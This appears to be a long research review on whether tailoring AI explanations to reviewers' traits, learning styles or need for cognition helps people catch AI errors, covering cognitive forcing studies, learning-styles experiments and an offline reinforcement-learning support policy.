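The simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with one of the forcing designs. In these cases, the first group picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people with the forcing designs and 49% for people with no AI. Over all the meals, though, the forcing designs gave no advantage (57% compared with 56%), probably because people rejected some good advice as well as bad. People also found these designs more complex to use.

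The benefit was larger among people high in need for cognition, whose acceptance of the wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. Among people low in it, acceptance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites this kind of result as a reason to consider the trait when adapting support. But both groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions with forcing, so an organization that wanted to reduce overreliance would choose the same design for both.

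Later results have been less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog*, 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people saw only part of an explanation and had to work out the rest. In two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, this reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but a full explanation worked better.

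The closest test to overseeing an AI agent is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), in which 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks contained a planted error. Some participants were prompted to identify the assumptions behind a step in the plan, some to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some to do both, while others had no prompt. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who considered changes, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no prompt. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, the odds of a correct judgment were less than half as high with the assumptions prompt as with none. An organization that imposed that prompt on everyone might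 slow its reviewers down without improving their judgments, or might make their judgments worse.

### What tailoring costs

Tailoring explanations to reviewers' traits requires an employer to keep psychological profiles of its staff, built from questionnaires or perhaps eye tracking. People can stop using a music app that profiles them, but they may find it hard to refuse an employer. A record that a reviewer is low in conscientiousness could affect their pay or promotion. A reviewer who suspects this has good reason to answer the questionnaire as a conscientious person would, and the explanations would then be tailored to traits the reviewer doesn't have.

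Other kinds of tailoring are less intrusive. Asking programmers how well they know Go is an ordinary part of assigning work. A record of each person's missed errors is more sensitive, though hospitals already test mammogram readers on known cases. Nimmo and colleagues object that a long questionnaire is worthwhile only for people who use a system repeatedly. The objection is sound for laypeople, but overseers may use the same tool every day for years.

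Each additional version of an explanation requires more testing. Telling a 70% catch rate from a 60% one takes 360 errors, which twenty reviewers could share at 18 each. If the organization sorted the reviewers into six groups, by three levels of knowledge and two cognitive styles, and wanted equally good evidence for each group, it would need 2,160 errors, or 108 per reviewer. It might have to repeat the testing whenever an updated AI made different mistakes. If a model writes a new explanation for every reader, the organization can test only the model's average performance, because there are no fixed versions.

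Tailoring also makes it harder for overseers to help one another. Two radiologists who disagree about a scan can normally look at it together. If one has seen a heat map and the other a written explanation, they must first work out whether they disagree because they read the scan differently or because the software showed them different things. Letting each open the other's version would help, but take time.

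These drawbacks matter most when explanations are finely tailored. Keeping one version for novices and another for experts would only double the testing, which a team with many novices might well accept.

### A common core with optional detail

One compromise is to give everyone the same core explanation, with optional notes for those who want more. For the pneumonia model, the core would be the finding, the counts and the limits of the test. A physician could open a note on what it means to switch off part of a model, and an engineer could open one on why hospitals use portable scanners. Nobody would need to be profiled, and experts could quickly skip the notes they didn't need. Colleagues could still be sure they had seen the same essential facts.

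The risk is that people won't open what they need, as happened with some students in the tutoring research. Many of Warren and colleagues' participants likewise skipped a document when they had an explanation to read instead. Making overseers ask for the facts therefore probably does harm, and anything they need to catch an error belongs in the core. But making them ask for the AI's opinion may do some good, since Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between hiding the AI's suggestion behind a button and their other two forcing designs.

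Some would go further and let overseers choose their whole explanation. Gor and colleagues recommend giving people more control over when the AI takes part, based on a stage of the quiz in which AI teammates could answer without asking. Teams could turn off an AI they didn't trust. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points this way than they would have by leaving the AI on, and that they captured 79% of the possible gain. But they chose the best moment only 9% of the time, and they usually acted too late, after the AI had lost them points.

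Those players could see the AI's mistakes within seconds. An overseer who picks an explanation usually gets no such feedback and has to go by how helpful it seems. In the false-trust experiment, people rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the two-sided version 72%, yet they accepted the most wrong answers with the one-sided argument. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of those were wrong. Letting overseers add to the core would be safer than letting them remove parts of it.

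A common core still has a weakness, because every overseer is likely to miss the same errors if its layout buries an important detail. Suppose two reviewers check each change and each catches 64% of the errors. If their misses are independent, 13% of errors get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 36% get past both, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Giving them different explanations could reduce the overlap, but the organization doesn't need to know anything about either reviewer to do this. It could arrange the same facts in two ways, assign the versions at random, and have the reviewers compare what they found.

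## Do people learn better when presentation matches their style?

Schools have spent decades trying to fit lessons to learners, so education has far more evidence than AI research on fitting presentation to the individual. Much of this effort assumes that people have learning styles, meaning that different people learn best from different forms of the same material. The most popular version of this idea, the matching hypothesis, holds that people learn more when the form fits their style, so a visual learner should get pictures and a verbal learner words. If that is right, perhaps one overseer should get a diagram of what an AI agent did and another a paragraph.

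Most teachers believe the hypothesis. In a survey of 242 teachers cited in *Providing Instruction Based on Students' Learning Style Preferences Does Not Improve Learning* (Rogowsky, Calhoun and Tallal, 2020), 93% of those in Britain and 96% of those in the Netherlands agreed with it.

### How researchers sort people by style

Researchers and test publishers have proposed many ways to divide people by learning style. *Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008) cites a review that counted 71 schemes, though the reviewers did not consider their list complete. Two divisions matter most for written explanations.

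One learning-style scheme separates visual from verbal people. Researchers usually measure this difference with a questionnaire, such as the Verbalizer-Visualizer Questionnaire, which asks how much people like working with words or pictures. Versions for schools often add listening and hands-on activity.

The other division separates wholistic people, who supposedly take in a situation as a whole, from analytic people, who supposedly break it into parts. A wholistic overseer might want an overview of an agent's changes first, and an analytic one a list of the individual edits. The psychologist Richard Riding's Cognitive Styles Analysis measures both divisions by timing people's answers on a computer. The wholistic-analytic part compares how fast someone judges whether two patterns are the same with how fast they find a simple shape inside a complex one.

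Measures of learning style are often unreliable, and in one survey of 92 learning-styles researchers, reliability was among their main worries about the field. Rogowsky and colleagues describe a study in which Martin gave 394 secondary students two inventories with similar categories and found no correlation between the results. Martin concluded that teachers would learn as much by assigning students styles from one of the inventories at random.

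The inventory that Rogowsky and colleagues used with fifth graders is more reliable. When children take it twice, their visual scores correlate at 0.73 and their auditory scores at 0.92. But if scores are normally distributed and a school splits the children at the median visual score, about 24% will change groups when they retake it. Many people also have no clear style. Of the 107 children with complete results, 73 had similar preferences for seeing and listening.

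Liking a format is also different from being good with it. In *Three Facets of Visual and Verbal Learners*, Mayer and Massa gave 95 college students 14 measures related to visual and verbal learning. Style questionnaires, preferences between pictures and words, and tests of spatial ability fell into separate clusters. A column published by the AFT, an American teachers' union, similarly distinguishes a style, which is a way of thinking that a person favors, from an ability, which is something they can do more or less well. The column also notes that strength in one ability does not make up for weakness in another.

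The wholistic-analytic division blurs this distinction, because finding a hidden shape is a task with a right answer. A meta-analysis of 42 studies found that schoolchildren who are good at separating a detail from its background, a trait called field independence, tend to do better at school (r = 0.31). We would expect this correlation if the trait were partly an ability, but it doesn't show which format a teacher should give any student.

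### What would count as proof

Pashler and colleagues set a standard of proof that later researchers have widely adopted. An experimenter must sort learners into at least two groups by style, randomly assign the members of each group to different formats, and give everyone the same test. The results must show a crossover interaction, meaning that a different format works best for each group.

This standard is less strict than it may seem. It can be met even if one group outscores the other in every format. It would also be met by a crossover in which visual learners did better with words and verbal learners with pictures, which would refute the matching hypothesis but still be a reason to sort people. Pashler and colleagues also concede that sorting might be worthwhile without a crossover if extra help benefited only one group, since a school could save the cost of giving it to everyone.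 They found no such result in the learning-styles literature.

Among thousands of publications, they found only one study that even arguably met the standard. Sternberg and colleagues (1999) tested 324 gifted high-school students and selected 112 who were much stronger in one of three abilities (analytical, creative or practical) than in the other two. In a summer psychology course at Yale, students whose teaching matched their strongest ability did better on two of three kinds of assessment. But the researchers removed outlying scores without saying why and didn't report the average raw scores for each condition. The study also sorted students by ability, not by how they liked to learn.

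Pashler and colleagues concluded that schools had no good reason to use learning-style tests. They left open the possibility that some versions of the idea were true, because nobody had properly tested most of them.

### Experiments that met the standard

Three experiments by Massa and Mayer (2006), which Pashler and colleagues describe, come closest to an overseer's situation. College students took a computer lesson in electronics. For difficult material, help screens gave some students extra text and others diagrams. The researchers then sorted the students into visual and verbal learners using nearly 20 measures of preference and ability.

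The preferences were real, since they predicted which kind of help students would choose. But students whose help matched their preference did no better on the test. This held for every measure the researchers used to sort them, even though one or two false positives would not have been surprising with so many measures.

Cook and colleagues (2009) tested a different kind of matching with 123 doctors training in internal medicine. They expected "sensing" learners to do better when a clinical problem came before the information needed to solve it, and "intuitive" learners to do better with the reverse order. The results did not support this. These doctors resemble professional overseers more than most students do, but their task was still to learn.

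Rogowsky, Calhoun and Tallal, in *Matching Learning Style to Instructional Method* (2015), followed the standard. They gave 121 college-educated adults a commercial learning-style inventory and randomly assigned 61 of them to hear or read part of *Unbroken*, a nonfiction book about the Second World War. The recording lasted about 16 minutes. Everyone then answered the same 48 written questions immediately and again two weeks later. The comparison of styles used the 41 people who clearly preferred either listening or reading.

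| Average number correct out of 48 | Audiobook | E-text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred listening, same day | 29.8 | 31.4 |
| Preferred reading, same day | 34.6 | 34.2 |
| Preferred listening, two weeks later | 26.6 | 28.1 |
| Preferred reading, two weeks later | 32.7 | 31.8 |

Both groups did slightly better with the format they didn't prefer, on both occasions, though the differences could easily be due to chance. People who preferred reading got about four more questions right than people who preferred listening, whichever format they used.

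With only 41 people, this experiment can't exclude a moderate benefit. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of about four questions on the same-day test to a gain of about two (0.4 standard deviations). A second analysis used separate tests of listening and reading comprehension, taken by all 121 people, to check whether preferences reflected skill. The correlation between preferring listening and doing relatively better on the listening test was close to zero, and a stronger preference for listening went with lower listening scores (r = −0.31).

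Rogowsky and colleagues repeated that second comparison with the fifth graders. Each child took one comprehension test by reading and another by listening. Only 34 children had a clear style. The 22 visual learners averaged 39.1 and the 12 auditory learners averaged 28.6. Both groups did a little better when listening.

The inventory advises auditory learners to tell their teacher that they need to hear difficult material before reading about it. This advice could have harmed the auditory learners in this class, who were weaker at both skills and probably needed more reading practice. The Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity, warns that labelling students in this way is likely to undermine their belief that effort will help. An employer who labels a programmer a visual reviewer could similarly discourage that person from getting better at reading code.

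People may also compensate for an unsuitable format. In experiments with material that people could treat as either words or pictures, verbalizers and visualizers did try to use their preferred mode, according to the University of Virginia's *Tailoring Instruction to Learning Styles (Still) Doesn't Help Students*. If readers can turn a sentence into a mental picture when they want one, giving them a picture should matter less.

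### Crossovers that depend on ability

Crossovers are easier to find when researchers sort people by ability. Pashler and colleagues describe an experiment by Cramer and colleagues (1989) in which fourth graders learned about fractions either from a teacher who led them through each example or by working at their own pace. On harder problems, children who were good at finding hidden shapes did better at their own pace, while the others did better with the teacher. Pashler and colleagues treat the hidden-shapes test as a measure of ability, but someone who treats it as a measure of style could count this result as support for the wholistic-analytic division.

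Callender and McDaniel (2007) gave college-age readers a textbook chapter with or without questions inserted in the text. The questions helped people who have trouble connecting what they read into a coherent whole, but only with the points the questions covered. People who connect ideas easily gained nothing from the questions and did worse on the other points, a pattern that resembles the expertise reversal effect.

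Such results are not dependable either. In two other experiments, one with 117 grade-school pupils and one with 146 ninth graders, the researchers expected weaker students to do better with more structure. In the first, they found no interaction with ability. In the second, they found none on essay questions, and on multiple-choice questions the interaction was the opposite of what they expected, with weaker students doing better under the less structured methods. Sorting people by skill at a specific mental task, such as connecting ideas in a text, looks more promising than sorting them by general ability, and both look more promising than asking what they like.

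### Why the reviews seem to disagree

The reviews report results that seem at first to conflict. Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025) summarizes work by John Hattie and Timothy O'Leary, who drew on 17 earlier meta-analyses. ABP's *From Categories to Clarity* puts the total sample at 105,000. The average benefit in studies that tested matching was 0.04 standard deviations, practically nothing. Studies that correlated styles with achievement found an average correlation of 0.24, equivalent to a difference of about half a standard deviation.

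Hattie and O'Leary attribute the second number to a confusion between styles and strategies. A questionnaire may measure whether students look for connections between ideas or break a problem into steps. These are good ways to study, and students who use them tend to get better marks. This is a reason to teach everyone the strategies, but it isn't evidence that students who don't use them need a different lesson.

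A 2024 meta-analysis is harder to dismiss because it included only comparisons of matched and unmatched instruction. It pooled 21 studies with 1,712 participants and found that matching had an average benefit of 0.31 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.57). But at least two style groups each did better with their matching format on only 11 of the 42 outcome measures (26%).

Matching can show an average benefit without a crossover because the average depends on the difference between the groups' gains from the same format. In one of the 21 studies, Rassaei (2018) had 62 people learning English read passages in which definitions of new words appeared as text or played as audio. On average across four vocabulary measures, auditory learners did better with audio by about 2.2 standard deviations, and visual learners also did better with audio, by about 1.4. In a meta-analysis,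 these results count as a benefit of 2.2 from matching for auditory learners and a loss of 1.4 for visual learners, which average to a benefit of 0.4.

A teacher who acted on that average would have given the visual learners text, which was much worse for them. They made up 30 of the 62 students, so the class would have done about 0.7 standard deviations worse with matching than with audio for everyone. The meta-analysis compares matching with mismatching, so it can't show whether matching works better than giving everyone the best single format.

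The 26% figure is not clear evidence of real crossovers. The researchers counted a crossover whenever both groups did better with matching, however small the differences. If the two formats were equally good and style made no difference, that would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. But chance should produce the reverse pattern, with both groups doing worse with matching, just as often, and that occurred in only four measures. So a few of these studies may have found a real effect.

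If there is a real matching effect, nobody knows what it is. The 11 crossovers come from seven studies on subjects as different as energy education, vocabulary and flying a simulator. Two of the largest effects come from groups of 13 and 18 people. True effects seem to vary widely between studies, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.9 around the average of 0.31.

Only five of the 21 studies met the quality standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government program that reviews education research, and most of the studies with crossovers did not. Many failed partly because they didn't report how reliable their measures were. An unreliable style test puts people in the wrong group, which should hide a real benefit rather than inflate it. The analysis found no significant difference in results between better and worse studies, but with only five good ones it was very unlikely to detect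 one.

Two other features of the studies probably did inflate the average. In 85% of the studies, researchers excluded some participants with no clear style, so the figure applies mainly to people whom matching should help most. In most studies, researchers also asked participants about their style shortly before the lesson, which could lead them to expect matching material to help. Moser and Zumbach (2015) tested this by giving students false results from a style test. Students did better with material that matched the false label, while matching their actual style made no difference.

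None of this fully explains the gap between 0.04 and 0.31. The 2024 analysis covered only schemes based on seeing, hearing, reading and doing, and the low end of its confidence interval is almost as low as Hattie and O'Leary's figure. The University of Virginia page cites a review of later experiments. Of the 16 that were good enough to interpret, 13 supported no theory of styles, and the other three supported two different theories.

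Matching would not be worth the effort even if it improved learning by 0.31 standard deviations. The 2024 analysis cites research in which removing interesting but irrelevant material from a lesson improved learning by 0.33 standard deviations, and dividing a lesson into short segments improved it by 0.32. Both changes require only one version of the lesson and no test of learners' styles.

### Feeling that one has learned

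If matching does so little, its popularity needs another explanation. Abby Knoll and colleagues at Central Michigan University looked for one in *Learning style, judgements of learning, and learning of verbal and visual information* (2016). According to Jarrett's *It feels as though we learn better via our preferred learning style* (2016), 52 women filled in a questionnaire about words and pictures, then studied 30 pairs of words and 30 pairs of pictures. They predicted how likely they were to remember one item in a pair when shown the other, immediately for some pairs and after a delay for others.

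People were more confident that they would remember pairs in the format they preferred, whether words or pictures. But their preferences had no relation to what they remembered or to how accurate their predictions were. Everyone tended to remember pictures better.

The extra confidence appeared only in immediate predictions. Jarrett suggests that people who predict after a delay first try to recall the pair, which shows them whether they can. An immediate prediction depends more on how easy the material felt.

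This matters for oversight because reviewers use their sense of having understood to decide when to stop checking. Suppose a reviewer who likes diagrams gets a diagram of a change to a login system. She follows it easily, feels that she understands the change and approves it. If Knoll's result applies, the diagram would make her more confident than a paragraph would, but no more likely to notice a missing security check. She also decides right after looking, when this kind of confidence seems to be strongest. Before she approves the change, a tool could have her test her understanding by hiding the diagram and writing down what happens after a failed login. Nobody in these experiments was checking an AI, though.

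The finding comes from a small sample and a simple memory task, and a follow-up had more mixed results. In *The Effect of Visual and Verbal Learning Style Preferences on Metacognitive Judgments*, Stevens (2022) found that preferences were related to some judgments but not others, and also to some aspects of memory. Asking people about their learning styles beforehand also seemed to make them rely on those styles more when judging how well they had learned. An employer who gives reviewers a style questionnaire might therefore create some of the false confidence.

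### From learning a lesson to checking an AI

These results make it less likely that matching explanations to styles would help overseers, but overseeing AI differs enough from the tasks studied that a benefit is still possible. Unlike a student taking a test, an overseer can usually keep the explanation on the screen and compare it with the AI's output. Rogowsky and colleagues did not let participants go back over a passage in either of their studies, but code reviewers reread all the time.

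Participants in these experiments also had to get through all the material, whereas many overseers skip explanations. Matching might help if it got people to read more. Rogowsky and colleagues mention a study in which 151 elementary-school children got more involved in activities that fitted their assessed style, but the researchers didn't measure whether the children learned more. If a preferred format gets overseers to read, a button that switches between text and a diagram would let them choose it without a questionnaire.

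Matching presentation to the person might also help them work faster, but most of these experiments measured how much people got right, not their speed. A reviewer who reads diagrams quickly could check more changes in an hour if given diagrams. But the evidence on preferences and skills suggests that asking people what they like is a poor way to find fast diagram readers, so a short timed test would be better.

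AI outputs vary more than the material in a single lesson, which counts against matching explanations to a reviewer's style. A diagram can show how data moves between ten parts of a program, which would take pages to describe, but it is a poor way to show that one condition in a login check has changed from "and" to "or". As Jarrett notes, the best format usually depends on the material, so a reviewer who always received diagrams would often get the wrong format.

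Any benefit is also likely to be small. If catch rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across overseers, as in the earlier example, a benefit of 0.04 standard deviations would raise the share of errors caught by 0.4 points. A benefit of 0.31 would raise it by about three points, but only compared with people who got the wrong format for their style. At a catch rate of 64%, an organization would need about 3,700 planted errors with each format to have an 80% chance of detecting the larger benefit at the usual 5% significance threshold, and about 225,000 to detect the smaller one.

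## Do personal traits change which AI explanations work?

Lessons and memory tasks provide only indirect evidence of how people check an AI. A few researchers have tested this more directly by measuring people's traits and then having them make decisions with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Such an experiment supports tailoring only if it finds a crossover, where people with different traits do best with different explanations. Finding that some people do better than others is not enough.

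### Two experiments with one kind of explanation

In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo and colleagues asked 149 people to act as social media moderators. An AI model had labelled 100 Wikipedia comments as toxic or non-toxic, and participants had 20 minutes to check as many as they could. For each comment, they saw the ten words that had most influenced the label, highlighted in the text and ranked in a bar chart. They could correct the label or tell the system that a word should count for more or less.

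The researchers recorded each person's age, gender, experience with AI and Big Five personality traits. They looked for links between these and four outcomes: engagement in finding mislabelled comments, trust in the system, how well people felt they understood it, and how well they actually understood it, as measured by a 15-point test.

Only actual understanding was clearly linked to any personal characteristic, and the effects were small. People scored about 1.1 points lower on the test of understanding for every 20 years of age, and about half a point lower for each point on the seven-point openness scale. Age and the five traits together explained about 11% of the variation in scores. No characteristic predicted engagement in finding mislabelled comments, the outcome closest to oversight. People who felt that they understood the system did no better on the test than people who didn't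 (r = 0.01).

The openness result is doubtful. Nimmo and colleagues suspect that their short questionnaire, with two questions per trait, measured openness badly. They also tested 32 pairs of a characteristic and an outcome, so we would expect one or two to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Three passed: age with understanding, openness with understanding, and openness with trust. Only the age result, with a p-value below 0.001 in one analysis, is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the sample was too small to rule out weak effects. People who differ by one standard deviation in a trait could still differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation in engagement.

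*Explain it Like I'm Me* (Khadar, Timma and colleagues, 2025) checked these findings with better measures, including a 44-question personality test and a ten-question test of machine-learning knowledge. The study also had 149 participants, who predicted whether people in a 1994 US census had earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged eight cases alone, then judged the same eight with an AI's prediction and a chart of how much each fact, such as education or working hours, had contributed to it. Nobody told them the cases were the same. The AI was right about four of the eight.

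Because people judged each case twice, the researchers could see how the AI changed their answers. They called reliance inappropriate when someone switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, or kept a wrong answer when the AI was right. This happened in 22% of judgments on average. The measure leaves out cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake, though an overseer would need to catch those too.

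When Khadar and colleagues tested demographics, experience and personality separately with ordinary linear models, they found almost no effects. They then tried generalized additive models, which can fit curves as well as straight lines. In these models, people who knew more about machine learning inappropriately relied on the AI less often. Gender predicted changes in trust, and conscientiousness predicted changes in confidence. When the researchers put all the characteristics into one model for each outcome, they found more effects, including some from combinations such as neuroticism with hours of experience.

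They conclude that the usual methods are too simple to capture how people differ. That may be partly right, but the finding about knowledge, the most relevant one for oversight, does not support it. The flexible model fitted a straight line to that relationship, so the linear models can't have missed it because it was curved. The effect was also no longer statistically significant once the model included the other characteristics (p = 0.895). When participants described their reasoning, those with more machine-learning experience were more likely to say they had leaned toward the AI's opinion, on cases where the AI was no more accurate than a coin toss.

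The combined models included 14 characteristics and combinations for each of five outcomes, making 70 tests. Twelve passed the 5% threshold, and we would expect three or four to do so by chance.

| Outcome | Effects that passed, out of 14 | Variation explained (adjusted R²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in trust | 5 | 26% |
| Change in own confidence | 3 | 23% |
| Confidence in the AI | 2 | 22% |
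| Inappropriate reliance | 2 | none |
| Predictions changed | 0 | under 1% |

Some of the effects on trust and confidence are probably real, although flexible models also find patterns in noise more easily, and nobody has tested these models on new people. The bottom two rows cover what people did with the AI's advice. Two of those 28 tests passed, about as many as we would expect by chance, and the models explained practically none of the variation. An employer trying to predict who would misuse the AI's advice would do about as well by predicting the average for everyone as by using these characteristics.

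The researchers in both experiments also showed every participant the same kind of explanation, so they could test whether traits predict how well people do, but not whether people would do better with an explanation matched to their traits. A larger sample wouldn't fix this. If older moderators understand highlighted words less well than younger ones, they may understand every alternative less well too. Nimmo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which designs would help older users.

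For the same reason, the lack of trait effects doesn't rule out tailoring. Suppose two equally large groups of moderators each catch 64% of errors with highlighted words, but one catches 60% with examples of similar comments and the other catches 70%. A study that used only highlighted words would find no difference between the groups. Yet the moderators would catch 67% of errors overall if each group got its better format, compared with 65% if everyone got the examples.

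Khadar and colleagues notice a pattern in earlier research that may explain some of the disagreement. Traits have tended to matter when explanations told people why they were seeing a recommendation or a hint, as in the tutoring studies, and to matter less when people used explanations to make a decision. Overseers use explanations to make decisions, so the pattern suggests that traits may matter less for them, although it comes from comparing very different studies.

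### Need for cognition and four kinds of explanation

Neither experiment measured need for cognition, which Nimmo and colleagues list among the more promising traits. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, measured it and also varied the explanation. They asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications, after eight practice cases with feedback. One group saw only the applications. Another also saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy in testing, which was 83%. The other four groups saw all of this plus one kind of explanation:

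- similar past applications and what the AI had predicted for them
- a bar chart of how much each fact about the applicant had counted for or against the prediction
- an if-then rule that led to the prediction
- counterfactuals, which are changes to the application that would have led the AI to predict the opposite

The AI was right about five of the eight loans, so participants had errors to catch. They mostly failed to catch them. On average, they accepted 70% of the right predictions and 77% of the wrong ones. The AI's confidence seems to have guided them more than its correctness, since they accepted 84% of its high-confidence predictions and 61% of its low-confidence ones. (Two of the three wrong predictions had high confidence.)

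Need for cognition made no detectable difference. Among the 192 people who saw explanations, those above and below the median were about equally accurate (p = 0.78) and found the task about equally difficult. The estimate makes an accuracy gap of more than five percentage points unlikely. Both groups ranked the facts about the applicant as most important to their decision, followed by the explanation and then by the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy. Cau and Spano had expected people low in need for cognition to go by the AI's prediction and treat the explanation as a last resort.

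These explanations were on the screen from the start, so the result fits the research on music recommendations, in which need for cognition stopped mattering when people no longer had to click to see an explanation. Cau and Spano suggest another reason, that the trait matters less as a task gets harder. They cite an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people solved difficult mazes with an AI's help. The researchers found no sign that need for cognition changed how explanations affected overreliance, possibly because the mazes were hard enough to make almost everyone rely on the AI.

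The loan study had most of what is needed to test tailoring: a measured trait (need for cognition), several explanations assigned at random, and decisions with right answers. But Cau and Spano report only whether the trait affected accuracy overall. They don't report testing whether different explanations worked best for users with high and low need for cognition. Such a test would have been weak anyway, because each explanation had about 48 users, or 24 in each half of the scale if they were evenly split. With groups that small, accuracy would have to differ by around ten points between two explanations for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

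Across all participants, counterfactuals came closest to significantly improving accuracy (p = 0.015), but missed the threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set to account for running several tests. Bar charts came next (p = 0.035). People found the counterfactuals harder to understand than the bar charts, so a system that gave people the explanations they found easiest might have steered them away from the most useful kind.

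### What reflective people prefer

*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) examines whether people who think more carefully want different explanations. It studies explanations for consumers who had been shown an online advertisement or had applied for a loan. Participants chose between explanations that differed in three ways at once: they listed the facts behind a decision or gave a counterfactual, mentioned three facts or six, and were specific or general. A specific explanation for an advertisement named a website the person had visited, while a general one gave a category, such as sports.

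Ramon and colleagues also gave participants the cognitive reflection test. Each question has a tempting wrong answer, so a high score suggests that someone stops to think before answering. People with higher scores more strongly preferred specific facts. The researchers treat the score as a measure of cognitive style, but a test with right answers also measures ability.

Preferences also depended on the decision. On average, people wanted specific facts about loans and more general ones about advertisements. They disliked counterfactuals in most cases, but disliked them less after a refusal, when a counterfactual tells the applicant what would have got the loan approved. A designer could adapt explanations to the type of decision without testing anyone's cognitive style.

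Nobody in this research had to find an error, so it can't show whether reflective people make better use of specific facts. Specific facts are easier to check, which is a reason to expect them to help overseers in general. A reviewer can compare "removed the limit on failed logins" with the code, but can't easily check "improved the login process". If specific facts do help people catch errors, an organization should give them to everyone, including reviewers who prefer general explanations.

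### A system that learned when to help

*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports the most ambitious experiment. The researchers had a system learn from data which support would suit which people, instead of assuming this in advance. The system used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns which actions lead to the most reward. "Offline" means that it learned from records of earlier participants instead of experimenting on new ones.

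The task was to choose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. Daniel, for example, is 31, obese and not very active, and wants to lose weight and become more flexible. An exercise science specialist had decided the right answers. The two sets in each question differed on one consideration, which was the person's goal, the intensity they could manage, their safety or a medical condition.

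The system could give four kinds of support:

- no help
- an explanation without a recommendation, such as the fact that pilates supports flexibility
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation

When the AI was wrong, its explanation was true but irrelevant. For example, the explanation might be that running would give the most intense workout, when the person's goal was flexibility.

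The system chose among these based on five pieces of information. One was the consideration that decided the question, which had four possible values. The other four had two values each: whether the person was high or low in need for cognition, whether the AI was right or wrong about the question, whether the person had done well so far on questions about the same consideration, and whether they had done well on a few unaided questions at the start. This gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 possible situations, or states.

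Buçinca and colleagues wanted to improve both people's decisions and their knowledge of exercise. They defined the reward for each answer as

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

where p is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly and 0 if not, and d is the same for a later question on the same consideration, answered without help. The weight λ sets the goal. At λ = 0 only accuracy counts, at λ = 1 only learning counts, and at λ = 0.5 they count equally.

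To collect data, the researchers had 142 people answer 24 questions each with randomly chosen support. The system then estimated Q(s, a), the reward to expect from giving support a in state s. It did so by going through the records repeatedly and adjusting each estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α controls the size of each adjustment, s′ is the person's next state, and γ sets how much future rewards count. For accuracy, the researchers set γ to 0, so the estimate moves toward the share of people who answered correctly in that state with that support. If people in some state got 40% of questions right with a recommendation and 60% with no help, the system would give no help in that state. The system's policy consists of the best support for each state.

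About 3,400 answers covered 64 states with four kinds of support each, or only roughly 13 answers per combination. Many of the choices for individual states must therefore have been partly luck, so the experiments with new participants are a better guide to whether the policies worked.

In the first experiment, 316 people got support from the accuracy policy, the learning policy or a fixed rule that always showed a recommendation with an explanation. People with the accuracy policy made better decisions than people with the fixed rule, whether they were high or low in need for cognition. The second experiment, with 964 people, added a policy for both accuracy and learning, and two more comparisons: explanations alone and randomly chosen support. The accuracy policy beat the fixed rule and both new comparisons, again among people both high and low in need for cognition.

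The accuracy policy helped people do better than the AI alone. In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition got 75% of the answers right with the policy, compared with 71% for the AI and 59% for people without help. In the second, people low in the trait got 77% right, compared with 73% for the AI.

Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy, but not more than people who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. In the second, people with the learning policy did not learn significantly more than people with any other policy.

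### Where the improvement came from

The accuracy policies are good evidence that support should vary. To test whether it should vary with need for cognition, Buçinca and colleagues compared the policies the system learned for people high and low in that trait. Some difference would appear by chance, so they randomly relabelled participants as high or low 1,000 times and had the system learn new policies each time. The random divisions produced a larger difference than the real one about 10% of the time for accuracy (p = 0.10), but only about 0.2% of the time for learning (p = 0.002).

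Need for cognition therefore clearly affected only the policies for learning, and the system did not reliably improve learning. The contents of the best accuracy policies suggest that they are nearly the same for both groups, although a p-value of 0.10 does not prove this. When the AI was right, both policies mostly showed a recommendation with an explanation, and sometimes an explanation alone. When the AI was wrong, the policy for people high in need for cognition mostly gave no help, while the policy for people low in it either gave no help or offered the button.

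Even that difference is smaller than it looks, because most people low in need for cognition wouldn't press the button, so having it was much the same as having no help. In the original data, they clicked it 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people high in the trait. The system had found a real difference in behavior, but hiding the AI's wrong advice from everyone would have dealt with it equally well.

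The accuracy policies could hide wrong advice because the researchers told the system when the AI was wrong. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say they did it to keep other factors from confusing the results. Each question had only two options, so the system could have used this information to pick the right answer every time without a person. Most of the gain in accuracy probably came from this information, much as Modiste's best result came from matching support to the case.

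A real system would have to rely on the AI's confidence, which is a much weaker guide. Withholding every low-confidence prediction in the loan study would have hidden one of the three wrong predictions and three of the five right ones. Cau and Spano chose those loans to include confident mistakes, so withholding would work better on a typical set, but an overseer's hardest cases are those where the AI is confident and wrong.

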